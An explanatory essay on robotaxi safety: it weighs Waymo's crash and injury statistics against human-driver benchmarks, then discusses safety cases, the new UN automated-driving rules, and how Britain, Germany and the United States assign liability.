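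There is no evidence that a Waymo car caused any of these deaths. But leaving the crashes out would be unfair unless we also removed every blameless human driver from the benchmark. The simplest fair method is to count all vehicles in fatal crashes, whoever was at fault.

The human figures come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). On ordinary streets in four areas where Waymo operates, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove, and Waymo's cars were in two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer over that distance about 6 per cent of the time, so the record suggests fewer deaths but does not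 establish that there are fewer.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result. It relies partly on simulation instead. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

Simulation mattered even more when Waymo had little driverless experience. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covered only 65,000 driverless miles, along with 6.1 million miles driven with safety operators aboard. The researchers simulated what would have happened if the operators had never intervened, which added 29 simulated contacts to 18 real ones. The simulated results depend on how well the model predicts the reactions of other road users.

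### Injuries in Waymo's record

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles of driving. The counts in the table are approximate and come from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

| Crash category | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
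| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 86% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

Chance can't explain reductions this large. But the intervals account only for chance, and a badly chosen benchmark would make the comparison misleading no matter how many miles the cars drove.

Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but part of both drivers' records. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

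Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The serious-injury figure is less robust. When Waymo can't get a police report in time, it classes the severity as unknown and leaves the crash out of this category. If five such crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 86 per cent.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a crash involving one has fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that about half the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes they analysed were unoccupied. However, crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as injury crashes, and airbags open in empty cars too. Empty miles also make the rate per mile driven lower than the rate per mile of passenger travel. If half a fleet's miles were empty, it would drive two miles for each mile of passenger travel,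 and its 82 per cent reduction would fall to 64 per cent when compared with a private car making the same trip.

### An outside check

Companies have had to report even scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report theirs. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports on 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent of the crashes.

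On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over 50 million miles, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 per cent higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two such crashes there. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40 per cent less often, though chance could explain that difference.

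Judgements about police reports are subjective, but the agreement with Waymo's analysis is good evidence that the company has not simply made up its result. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest probably arises because Waymo weights its figure towards the dense districts it serves, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. Counting every injury crash Waymo has reported, its rate is 55 per cent below their average human rate of 1.49 across all four areas.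 This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that human drivers would not report.

Road type also matters. Almost half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published the mileage data needed to calculate separate crash rates for slow and fast streets.

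### What the critics add

The average driver may be the wrong comparison for a taxi. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans argued that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. They later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). The analysis was based on only three Waymo crashes, and Miller points out that one was the San Francisco crash in which the Waymo car was stopped at a red light.

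The revised report, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, describes Waymo's record as "encouraging" but still calls for a comparison with professional drivers. The request is sensible because these are the drivers robotaxis would most directly replace. Waymo replies that no public data allow such a comparison across a wide range of crash types.

An average can also hide conditions in which the cars do badly. Gizmodo reports a study that found fewer crashes for automated cars overall, but 5.25 times the human rate at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times when turning. The study pooled cars from an earlier period and matched crashes with other crashes, so its ratios don't measure how safe Waymo's current software is, but they are a good reason to publish results by time of day. Waymo says it can't yet adjust for time of day because its human mileage data are annual averages.

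Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that even if robotaxis prove safer, there are many better ways to prevent deaths. This is an argument against spending public money on robotaxis, but a weak one against letting a private company operate them, since a city can allow them and also lower its speed limits.

Researchers can't yet make the same comparison for Waymo's rivals, because those companies publish few or no mileage figures and no national rule requires them to. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars. That would be twice the human crash rate if the cars had driven 5 million miles, but half the human rate if they had driven 20 million.

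### Are totals what matter?

An imaginary fleet drives 200 million miles a year and has 200 injury crashes, while human drivers would have 400 over the same distance. But near stopped school buses, the fleet injures a child once every two years, while human drivers would do so once every 20.

The fleet comes out well ahead on total harm. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, a reader of Koopman defends judging by totals, asking whether some rare failures are worth accepting if the cars prevent many more deaths and injuries.

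But a regulator has more options than allowing the fleet as it is or banning it. If the fleet stopped during school journeys, which account for 5 per cent of its miles, and human drivers took over those trips, there would be about 10 more injury crashes a year and roughly one fewer injury to a child at a school bus every two years. A narrower remedy, such as having each car wait until the bus moves off, would protect the children and keep nearly all the other benefits. ALARP would require that remedy if it were cheap, but a positive risk balance would not, because the fleet already passes that test.

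**Total injuries can fall while the risk to one group rises.** Suppose human drivers injure 300 people in cars and 100 pedestrians, and a robotaxi fleet injures 80 people in cars and 120 pedestrians over the same distance. Total injuries fall by half, but pedestrians, including those who never ride in a robotaxi, bear extra risk without having agreed to it, while passengers get the ride and the added safety. A regulator could prevent this by requiring that no group face a higher risk than before.

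Waymo's record does not show such a transfer. The company reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have, 86 per cent fewer with cyclists and 82 per cent fewer with motorcyclists. The independent data include too few crashes to confirm the result for cyclists. Teoh and colleagues found three, a rate 19 per cent above that of human drivers, with an interval from 62 per cent below the human rate to well over three times that rate.

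**Extra traffic.** The effect of robotaxis on total crashes depends on how much human driving each robotaxi mile replaces. Waymo therefore uses the wrong calculation when it argues that it could cause a net rise in crashes only by increasing total traffic by more than 80 per cent. At 18 per cent of the human injury-crash rate, a fleet adds to injury crashes overall only if it drives more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it removes. That margin is comfortable when robotaxis replace cars, but a robotaxi trip that replaces a subway ride or a walk removes no human driving, so any crash on it is an additional one. Open Plans expects robotaxis to increase traffic in New York, partly because they would drive around empty when they couldn't park.

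### Will the past rate hold?

Waymo's comparison combines data from every software version used since its driverless service began. Splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, but combining it can hide a recent decline in safety. If cars running a new update had twice the usual injury rate over 4 million miles, the average rate over 271 million miles would rise by only about 1.5 per cent.

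Regular monitoring works better for common harms than for rare ones. At their average rate, Waymo's cars have about 11 injury crashes every four weeks. An update that doubled the rate would raise that number to about 21, and the company would probably notice within a month. If the update doubled the rate of fatal crashes, the expected number over four weeks would rise from about 0.12 to 0.24, a change too small to detect. Engineers therefore have to find such faults before release or infer them from less serious events.

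The school bus violations are a useful test of this premise. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars committed them perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He argues that either Waymo had missed the fault all along or new software introduced it. In the first case, millions of miles of good statistics had failed to reveal a serious fault. In the second, the earlier miles were a poor guide to the new software's safety because different software had driven them.

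New territory raises the same difficulty. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in places with little snow, so it is no evidence about freeways, where its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes. The percentage reduction in crashes in one city also may not apply in another. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but its human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. If its cars kept their average rate of 0.67 in a quiet town where human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, the reduction would be only 33 per cent.

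### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph at about 8.30 am, passing a queue of vehicles facing the other way. The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue, went round its front and crossed quickly in the gap behind a large SUV. The car braked but hit her. She got up, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

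Waymo says the car braked to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its model. The company calls this modeled driver *NIEON*, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The model is one way to quantify how a competent and careful driver would perform.

The difference between those two impact speeds comes from a small difference in response time. If the car braked at 7 m/s², it must have started braking about 3.6 metres before the impact. A driver who started braking 0.3 seconds later would have hit her at 14 mph. The faster response mattered because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

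A careful driver might also have been going more slowly. The next table assumes the same braking, with the faster response always beginning 3.6 metres from the child.

| Speed before braking | Impact speed with the car's response | Impact speed if braking starts 0.3 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 2 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

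A person driving at 10 mph would have avoided the collision even with the slower response, and the Waymo car would have avoided it at 15 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

Waymo's comparison measures how well the car responded once the girl appeared. It provides little evidence about whether the car should have been driving at 17 mph there, because it puts the model driver in the same situation. NHTSA's inquiry addresses that question. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, and the inquiry aims to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time.

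Many human drivers would have gone faster than 17 mph on that street, so the car may well have done better than the average driver. Whether it did as well as a careful driver depends on how fast we expect a careful driver to go beside a line of parents dropping off children. A better model would set its own speed before the child appears. Engineers could build one from recordings of good drivers passing schools.

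### Harm that crash counts miss

Crash counts leave out cases where a robotaxi obstructs an ambulance without touching it. During the Austin shooting, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, according to The Verge Today, which notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. Suppose stopped robotaxis delayed 100 ambulances a year by two minutes each. If one in 50 of those ambulances was going to a cardiac arrest, and the delay cut the patient's chance of survival by 15 percentage points, the delays would cause an average of 0.3 deaths a year, which would not appear in the fleet's crash record. To measure this harm, cities would have to match their dispatch records with the companies' records of where cars stopped.

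Close calls are also missing, such as a car driving between cones into a lane full of workers without hitting anyone. Regulators can count such violations directly.

Disasters that affect a whole fleet are the hardest to judge from past driving, because 4,000 cars that depend on the same software don't provide 4,000 independent tests of it. For a faulty update or an earthquake, the relevant experience is years of operation, not miles driven. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Six years without a disaster that killed dozens of people would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate higher than about one every two years. A disaster that had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would kill 50 people would add an average of half a death a year to the fleet's true risk, but the record so far would probably not show it.

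## Safety cases, approval and responsibility

A driving record is weak evidence about disasters that could strike a whole fleet at once. To show that one is unlikely, a company also has to argue from how it designs, tests and operates its cars. Engineers present this reasoning in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

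### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops in time for pedestrians on 30 mph streets". The evidence may be test results, calculations or operating records. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, says the argument must show that the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claim of acceptable safety.

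Test reports and compliance checklists lack the argument in a safety case that connects the evidence to the safety claim. A test report might record that a car stopped for a dummy pedestrian in 200 runs out of 200, and a checklist might record that the car has two braking systems, as a rule requires. Neither explains why 200 runs on a dry track in daylight are good evidence about a wet street at night. If the company can't explain this either, it needs more tests or a narrower claim.

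HORIBA MIRA's scheme has two safety cases, one from the manufacturer about the vehicle and one from the operator about the deployment. The division is useful because a car that is safe when one company operates it may be unsafe when another does, for instance if the second company has too few staff to collect stopped cars.

### A small safety case for a lost connection

Suppose a company wants to defend the claim "loss of the remote connection does not create unreasonable risk" for robotaxis on freeways. The cars drive themselves and sometimes request advice from remote staff. The subclaims, numbers and evidence in the table are illustrative.

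| Subclaim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** the car notices a lost connection within two seconds | Tests that cut the link in each direction, at many places and speeds | The radio shows a good signal, but the messages are a minute old |
| **Manoeuvre:** the car can stop without help wherever it might lose the link | Track tests and simulations with the link off | Staff were guiding the car through roadworks that it can't handle alone |
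| **Stopping place:** no more than 12 per cent of cars stop in a traffic lane | Records of earlier stops, and a survey of shoulders | Hundreds of cars stop at once and fill the shoulders |
| **Recovery:** someone moves the car within 20 minutes | Timed drills and dispatch records | The outage also cuts off the recovery crews' phones |

The 12 per cent comes from the earlier comparison of stopping places, which gave 16 serious-injury crashes per 100,000 stops on the shoulder and 301 in the lane, with a 20-minute wait. Suppose the company accepts at most 50 per 100,000 lost connections. If a share *x* of the cars stop in the lane, then

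16(1 − *x*) + 301*x* ≤ 50

so *x* can be no more than about 12 per cent. If 24 cars in a row avoided stopping in the lane, the company could be 95 per cent confident of meeting that limit, provided the trials were typical of real stops.

If recovery takes an hour instead of 20 minutes, the two risks rise to 28 and 901, and the permitted share falls to 2.5 per cent. The company would then need 119 successes in a row, about five times as much evidence about the software. Nobody would notice this effect of slow towing from separate reports on towing and software.

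A regional phone outage could defeat several subclaims together by stopping many cars at once and delaying the crews that collect them. Drills that disconnect one car at a time would not test for this, so the company would need to disconnect a large group of cars and have the recovery crews work without phones.

The main claim may also be too narrow. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars apparently kept their connection but waited too long for answers. In Austin, the answer arrived but was wrong. Even a sound argument about lost connections would cover neither event. A better claim would be that late, absent or wrong remote help does not create unreasonable risk, though this would be much harder to defend.

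### What UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 ask for

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL. Koopman was its main author. The standard requires an independently assessed safety case, but sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test. It lists subjects that the safety case has to address, from sensor faults and maintenance to foreseeable misuse. If a company thinks a required subject doesn't apply to its vehicle, it has to explain why. The lists help engineers avoid overlooking hazards, though no list can cover every hazard.

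Under UL 4600, companies should also attach *safety performance indicators* to their claims. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is probably false, even if nobody has been hurt. In the example above, the company could track the share of disconnected cars that stop in a lane. For roadworks, it could count how often cars enter closed lanes. Three Waymo cars did so on 9 November 2026, three days after a software update meant to reduce such entries. With a threshold of zero, the first entry would have been enough reason to withdraw a claim that the update had solved the problem.

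The technical specification ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on building a safe system and demonstrating its safety. BSI's *Road vehicles* says it covers design, verification and validation, and activities after deployment, for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, trucks and buses. *Verification* checks that a system meets its specification, and *validation* checks that a system that does so is safe in real use. Uber's software in Tempe worked as designed, so it might have passed verification but should have failed validation.

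The specification exempts systems that were in operation or under development before its publication. These include most robotaxis now on the road, although their makers can still follow the guidance.

### Deciding to release new software

A robotaxi company may change its software every few weeks, and each change can invalidate earlier safety evidence. If an update changes how cars predict pedestrians' movements, the brake tests remain valid but the tests of stopping for pedestrians may not. A safety case helps engineers find which evidence depends on the changed part. This is easier if the software has separate parts than if one large model does everything.

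Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) describes a release decision as an assessment of the risk that would remain if the company deployed a particular version. Reviewers compare that version with criteria covering predicted collisions, including severe ones; behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists; traffic rules; cybersecurity; cars that block the way; and problems already found in service. The company then considers all the criteria together to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

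Using several criteria prevents a good average from hiding one bad result. A version that reduced collisions but drove past more stopped school buses should fail on traffic rules. But Waymo doesn't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether a version was approved because it was safe or because the limits were loose. The school bus and closed-lane recalls show that software with serious faults could get through the company's release process.

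Aurora organises its safety case for driverless trucks around five claims: that the truck is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. It declared the case complete for its first route and began driverless deliveries in Texas in spring 2025. Within weeks, the truck manufacturer PACCAR asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but said the person wasn't needed for safety. Aurora's safety case was not enough for PACCAR, which had different responsibilities and perhaps a different tolerance for risk.

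### Two UN texts with one technical core

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for two closely matched sets of rules on automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the legal difference between them.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
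| Who uses it | The EU, Japan, South Korea and others that approve vehicle designs before sale | A broader group that includes the United States, China and Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals | A template that each country must put into its own law |
| Who reviews the safety case | The approval authority | An assessor that the country designates |

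Regulation 185 was still a draft after the vote, according to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will become law after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had predicted that this would take about one month.

GTR 26 needs further action in each country. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), signatories should start the process of adopting some or all of it, or explain in writing why they can't.

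Both texts apply to Level 3 systems and above. According to the Japanese co-chair of the working group that drafted them, they rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The older Regulation 157, by contrast, specifies a ten-second wait and a maximum deceleration. Such numbers suit a system that drives only on motorways, but nobody could set them for every situation a robotaxi meets in a city.

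A manufacturer must have a **safety management system**, a set of procedures for finding risks, assigning responsibility for them and correcting faults throughout the automated system's life. Auditors check these procedures. An authority can't retest every software update, so it relies partly on the organisation that produces the updates.

In its safety case, the manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The authority reviews the argument and may run its own tests to confirm parts of it. Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers choose how to compare the system with a human driver, provided they explain their method. They could use a model of a driver, a set of expected behaviours, or both.

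The choice of test can decide the result. In Santa Monica, Waymo's car did better than the company's model driver, but an assessor using a behaviour-based test might still have faulted its speed near the school. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, argues that the standard needs objective criteria before a regulator can enforce it.

Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. Simulation can cover thousands of rare events but may get the physics or other people's behaviour wrong. Track tests have real physics but cover few situations, and road driving is realistic but produces few rare hazards. Manufacturers must therefore also show that their test environments are credible. If a simulated car stops from 50 km/h in 14 metres and the real one takes 17, engineers have to correct the simulation before using it to predict near misses.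 Investigators of the Schiaparelli lander found this kind of gap only after the crash.

**Monitoring and reporting in service.** Vehicles must record safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must monitor their systems' performance after release. Consumer Reports describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on critical and significant events, and periodic reports on wider trends. A fault that occurs after approval should lead the manufacturer to revise the safety case.

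### What the reporting rules can miss

As of April, the draft did not require a report when a fallback ended in an unsafe place. SAE noted that the draft also left out conflicts with other traffic during the fallback. If a robotaxi completed its fallback by stopping in front of an ambulance, the event might therefore go unreported unless it met another criterion. The authority would then have less reason to question the manufacturer's claim about stopping places.

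GlobalAutoRegs lists changes to the rules that governments had already proposed by October 2026. Britain objected that the definition of "critical occurrence" was logically inconsistent and that no rule covered reactivating a system after a fault had cleared. It also wanted to consider requirements for cars that don't receive expected remote help. The European Commission proposed emergency recovery plans for fleet-wide failures, such as the one in Wuhan, and objective thresholds for which events to report.

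The Commission also wants manufacturers to track warning signs, such as following too closely, before anyone is hurt. In one set of recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, a measure of the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 per cent of the time. This is useful, but the recordings are of human drivers. Automated cars may crash for reasons that following distance doesn't reveal, such as misreading an officer's signal.

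Japan warned that when an *end-to-end* system fails, investigators may be unable to reproduce the failure or find its cause. In these systems, a single AI model does everything from interpreting the scene to deciding how to drive. A safety case for conventional software can include separate claims about detecting a pedestrian, predicting her path and planning a stop. If one model does all three, the manufacturer has less to inspect between the camera image and the steering command, so it needs more evidence from testing the whole car, or an independent monitor such as an emergency braking system.

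Guidance on applying the rules is also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption, so Regulation 185 could take effect more than a month before its guidance is adopted.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The classic warning about safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding years. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct, a danger that a competent safety case should have exposed.

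The Nimrod safety case had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as a document to finish rather than a way to check whether the aircraft was safe.

The engineer Nancy Leveson generalised the criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). If a company asks its engineers to argue that a system is safe, they will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe. A long safety case can make the problem worse, because few people will read all of it and a reviewer may mistake its length for thoroughness.

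The UN guidance shows how easily attention can shift to documents. One draft included the phrase "effective communication channels" inside and outside the company. A proposed revision covers only whether such channels exist. Another would focus on training plans, replacing a statement that companies should actively develop competence. An auditor can quickly check that a plan exists, but that doesn't show whether people follow it. In Tempe, Uber had a phone policy but seldom checked whether its operators obeyed it.

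Defenders of safety cases can answer part of this criticism. Checklists can become paperwork too, and regulators have no complete checklist for software that learns from examples. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the people who operate the equipment write them, and rename them "risk cases".

To counter confirmation bias, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, *Assurance 2.0*, requires the people writing a safety case to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim or argument might be wrong. They must answer each one with evidence, change the design, or record it as a remaining doubt. The right-hand column of the lost-connection table lists defeaters. An assessor can learn more from how a company dealt with them than from the number of tests it passed.

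Researchers have begun using language models to propose defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument in a safety case. Gohar and colleagues, in *CoDefeater* (2024), found that the models could identify both known defeaters and plausible new ones in safety cases for two systems. This could help engineers see faults they miss because they have worked on a design for too long. The models can't show that the list of defeaters is complete, and someone still has to judge which ones matter.

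Suppose 10 per cent of safety cases contain a serious flaw, and an outside assessor rejects 60 per cent of the flawed cases and none of the sound ones. Of every 100 cases, the assessor passes 90 sound ones and 4 flawed ones, so about 4 per cent of approved cases are still flawed. A second, equally good assessor would cut this to under 2 per cent if the two made independent mistakes, but would add little if both accepted the same mistaken assumption. A second assessor from a different field may therefore help more than one from the same field.

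Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The objection is strong because the company that writes the safety case also profits from its conclusion. An outside assessor paid by that company has a similar but weaker conflict of interest, so regulators need the power to see the evidence and commission tests themselves.

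### Who answers when nobody is driving

After the Tempe crash, criminal responsibility fell on the operator in the driver's seat. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. When the driver's seat is empty, the law has to assign the operator's duties to someone else.

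| | How the car drives | Running it from day to day | Who pays an injured person first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Authorised self-driving entity | Licensed operator | Usually the vehicle's insurer |
| Germany | Manufacturer | Vehicle's keeper, with a technical supervisor | Keeper's insurer |
| United States | Manufacturer, under federal safety law | Company with any permit the state requires | Depends on state law and the company's insurance |

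Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a car to be authorised only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The *authorised self-driving entity*, often the manufacturer or software developer, must make sure the car continues to meet that standard. When nobody inside is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems. If a car fails to recognise a siren, it is mainly the authorised entity that should explain why. If the car asks for help and no one answers, the operator has more to explain, but the entity should still explain why the car depended on an answer.

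When someone in the car remains available to take over, the Act generally protects that person from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. It also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or suffers serious injury. Separate inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame. An earlier law makes the insurer pay victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible, so victims don't have to identify the software fault themselves.

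Much of this system is not yet in place. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects British approval to draw on the UN rules, but notes that the government still has to write secondary legislation on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring. The government aims to implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

Since 2021, German law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas. The manufacturer must show the federal motor authority that the vehicle meets the technical requirements. The keeper, usually the company that runs the vehicle, has to maintain it and provide a *technical supervisor*, a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving function and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly and is not its driver.

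The keeper is liable for deaths and injuries even if nobody was at fault, up to 10 million euros per accident, and carries insurance for this. The victim can therefore recover money without showing whether the supervisor or the software made the mistake. The keeper's insurer may then try to recover the payment from the manufacturer. A new EU directive on defective products also makes it easier for injured people to recover money from the manufacturer. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets courts presume a defect in some cases that are too technical for a claimant to prove.

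In the United States, federal law covers vehicle design and safety defects, while states cover traffic law, licensing and most liability. Inside Global Tech wrote in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specific to automated driving was in force. Federal regulators therefore act mainly after vehicles are released, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. By October 2026, NHTSA was collecting comments on voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and roadworks. Comments are open until the end of July 2027.

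Regulators' powers depend on honest information. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise sent NHTSA a report that left out the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. A safety case would not have prevented this, since a company willing to omit a fact from a crash report could also omit it from a safety case. Giving regulators access to the vehicle's own records is better protection.

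States differ on who is responsible for a traffic offence. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law, and requires companies to get state authorisation to run driverless services commercially. In California, police have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which is not an ordinary traffic ticket, since July 2026. Regulators can use a series of these notices as evidence when deciding whether to restrict a permit.

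If the Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin had hit a child, Texas traffic law would have treated the system's owner as the operator, even though a remote agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer to the car's question. A civil court could still have examined the agent's training, the wording of the question and the software that accepted the answer. If the same crash had happened in Britain, regulators could have pursued both the authorised entity and the licensed operator. In Germany, the keeper's insurer would have had to pay the family up to the legal limit while the companies disputed fault.
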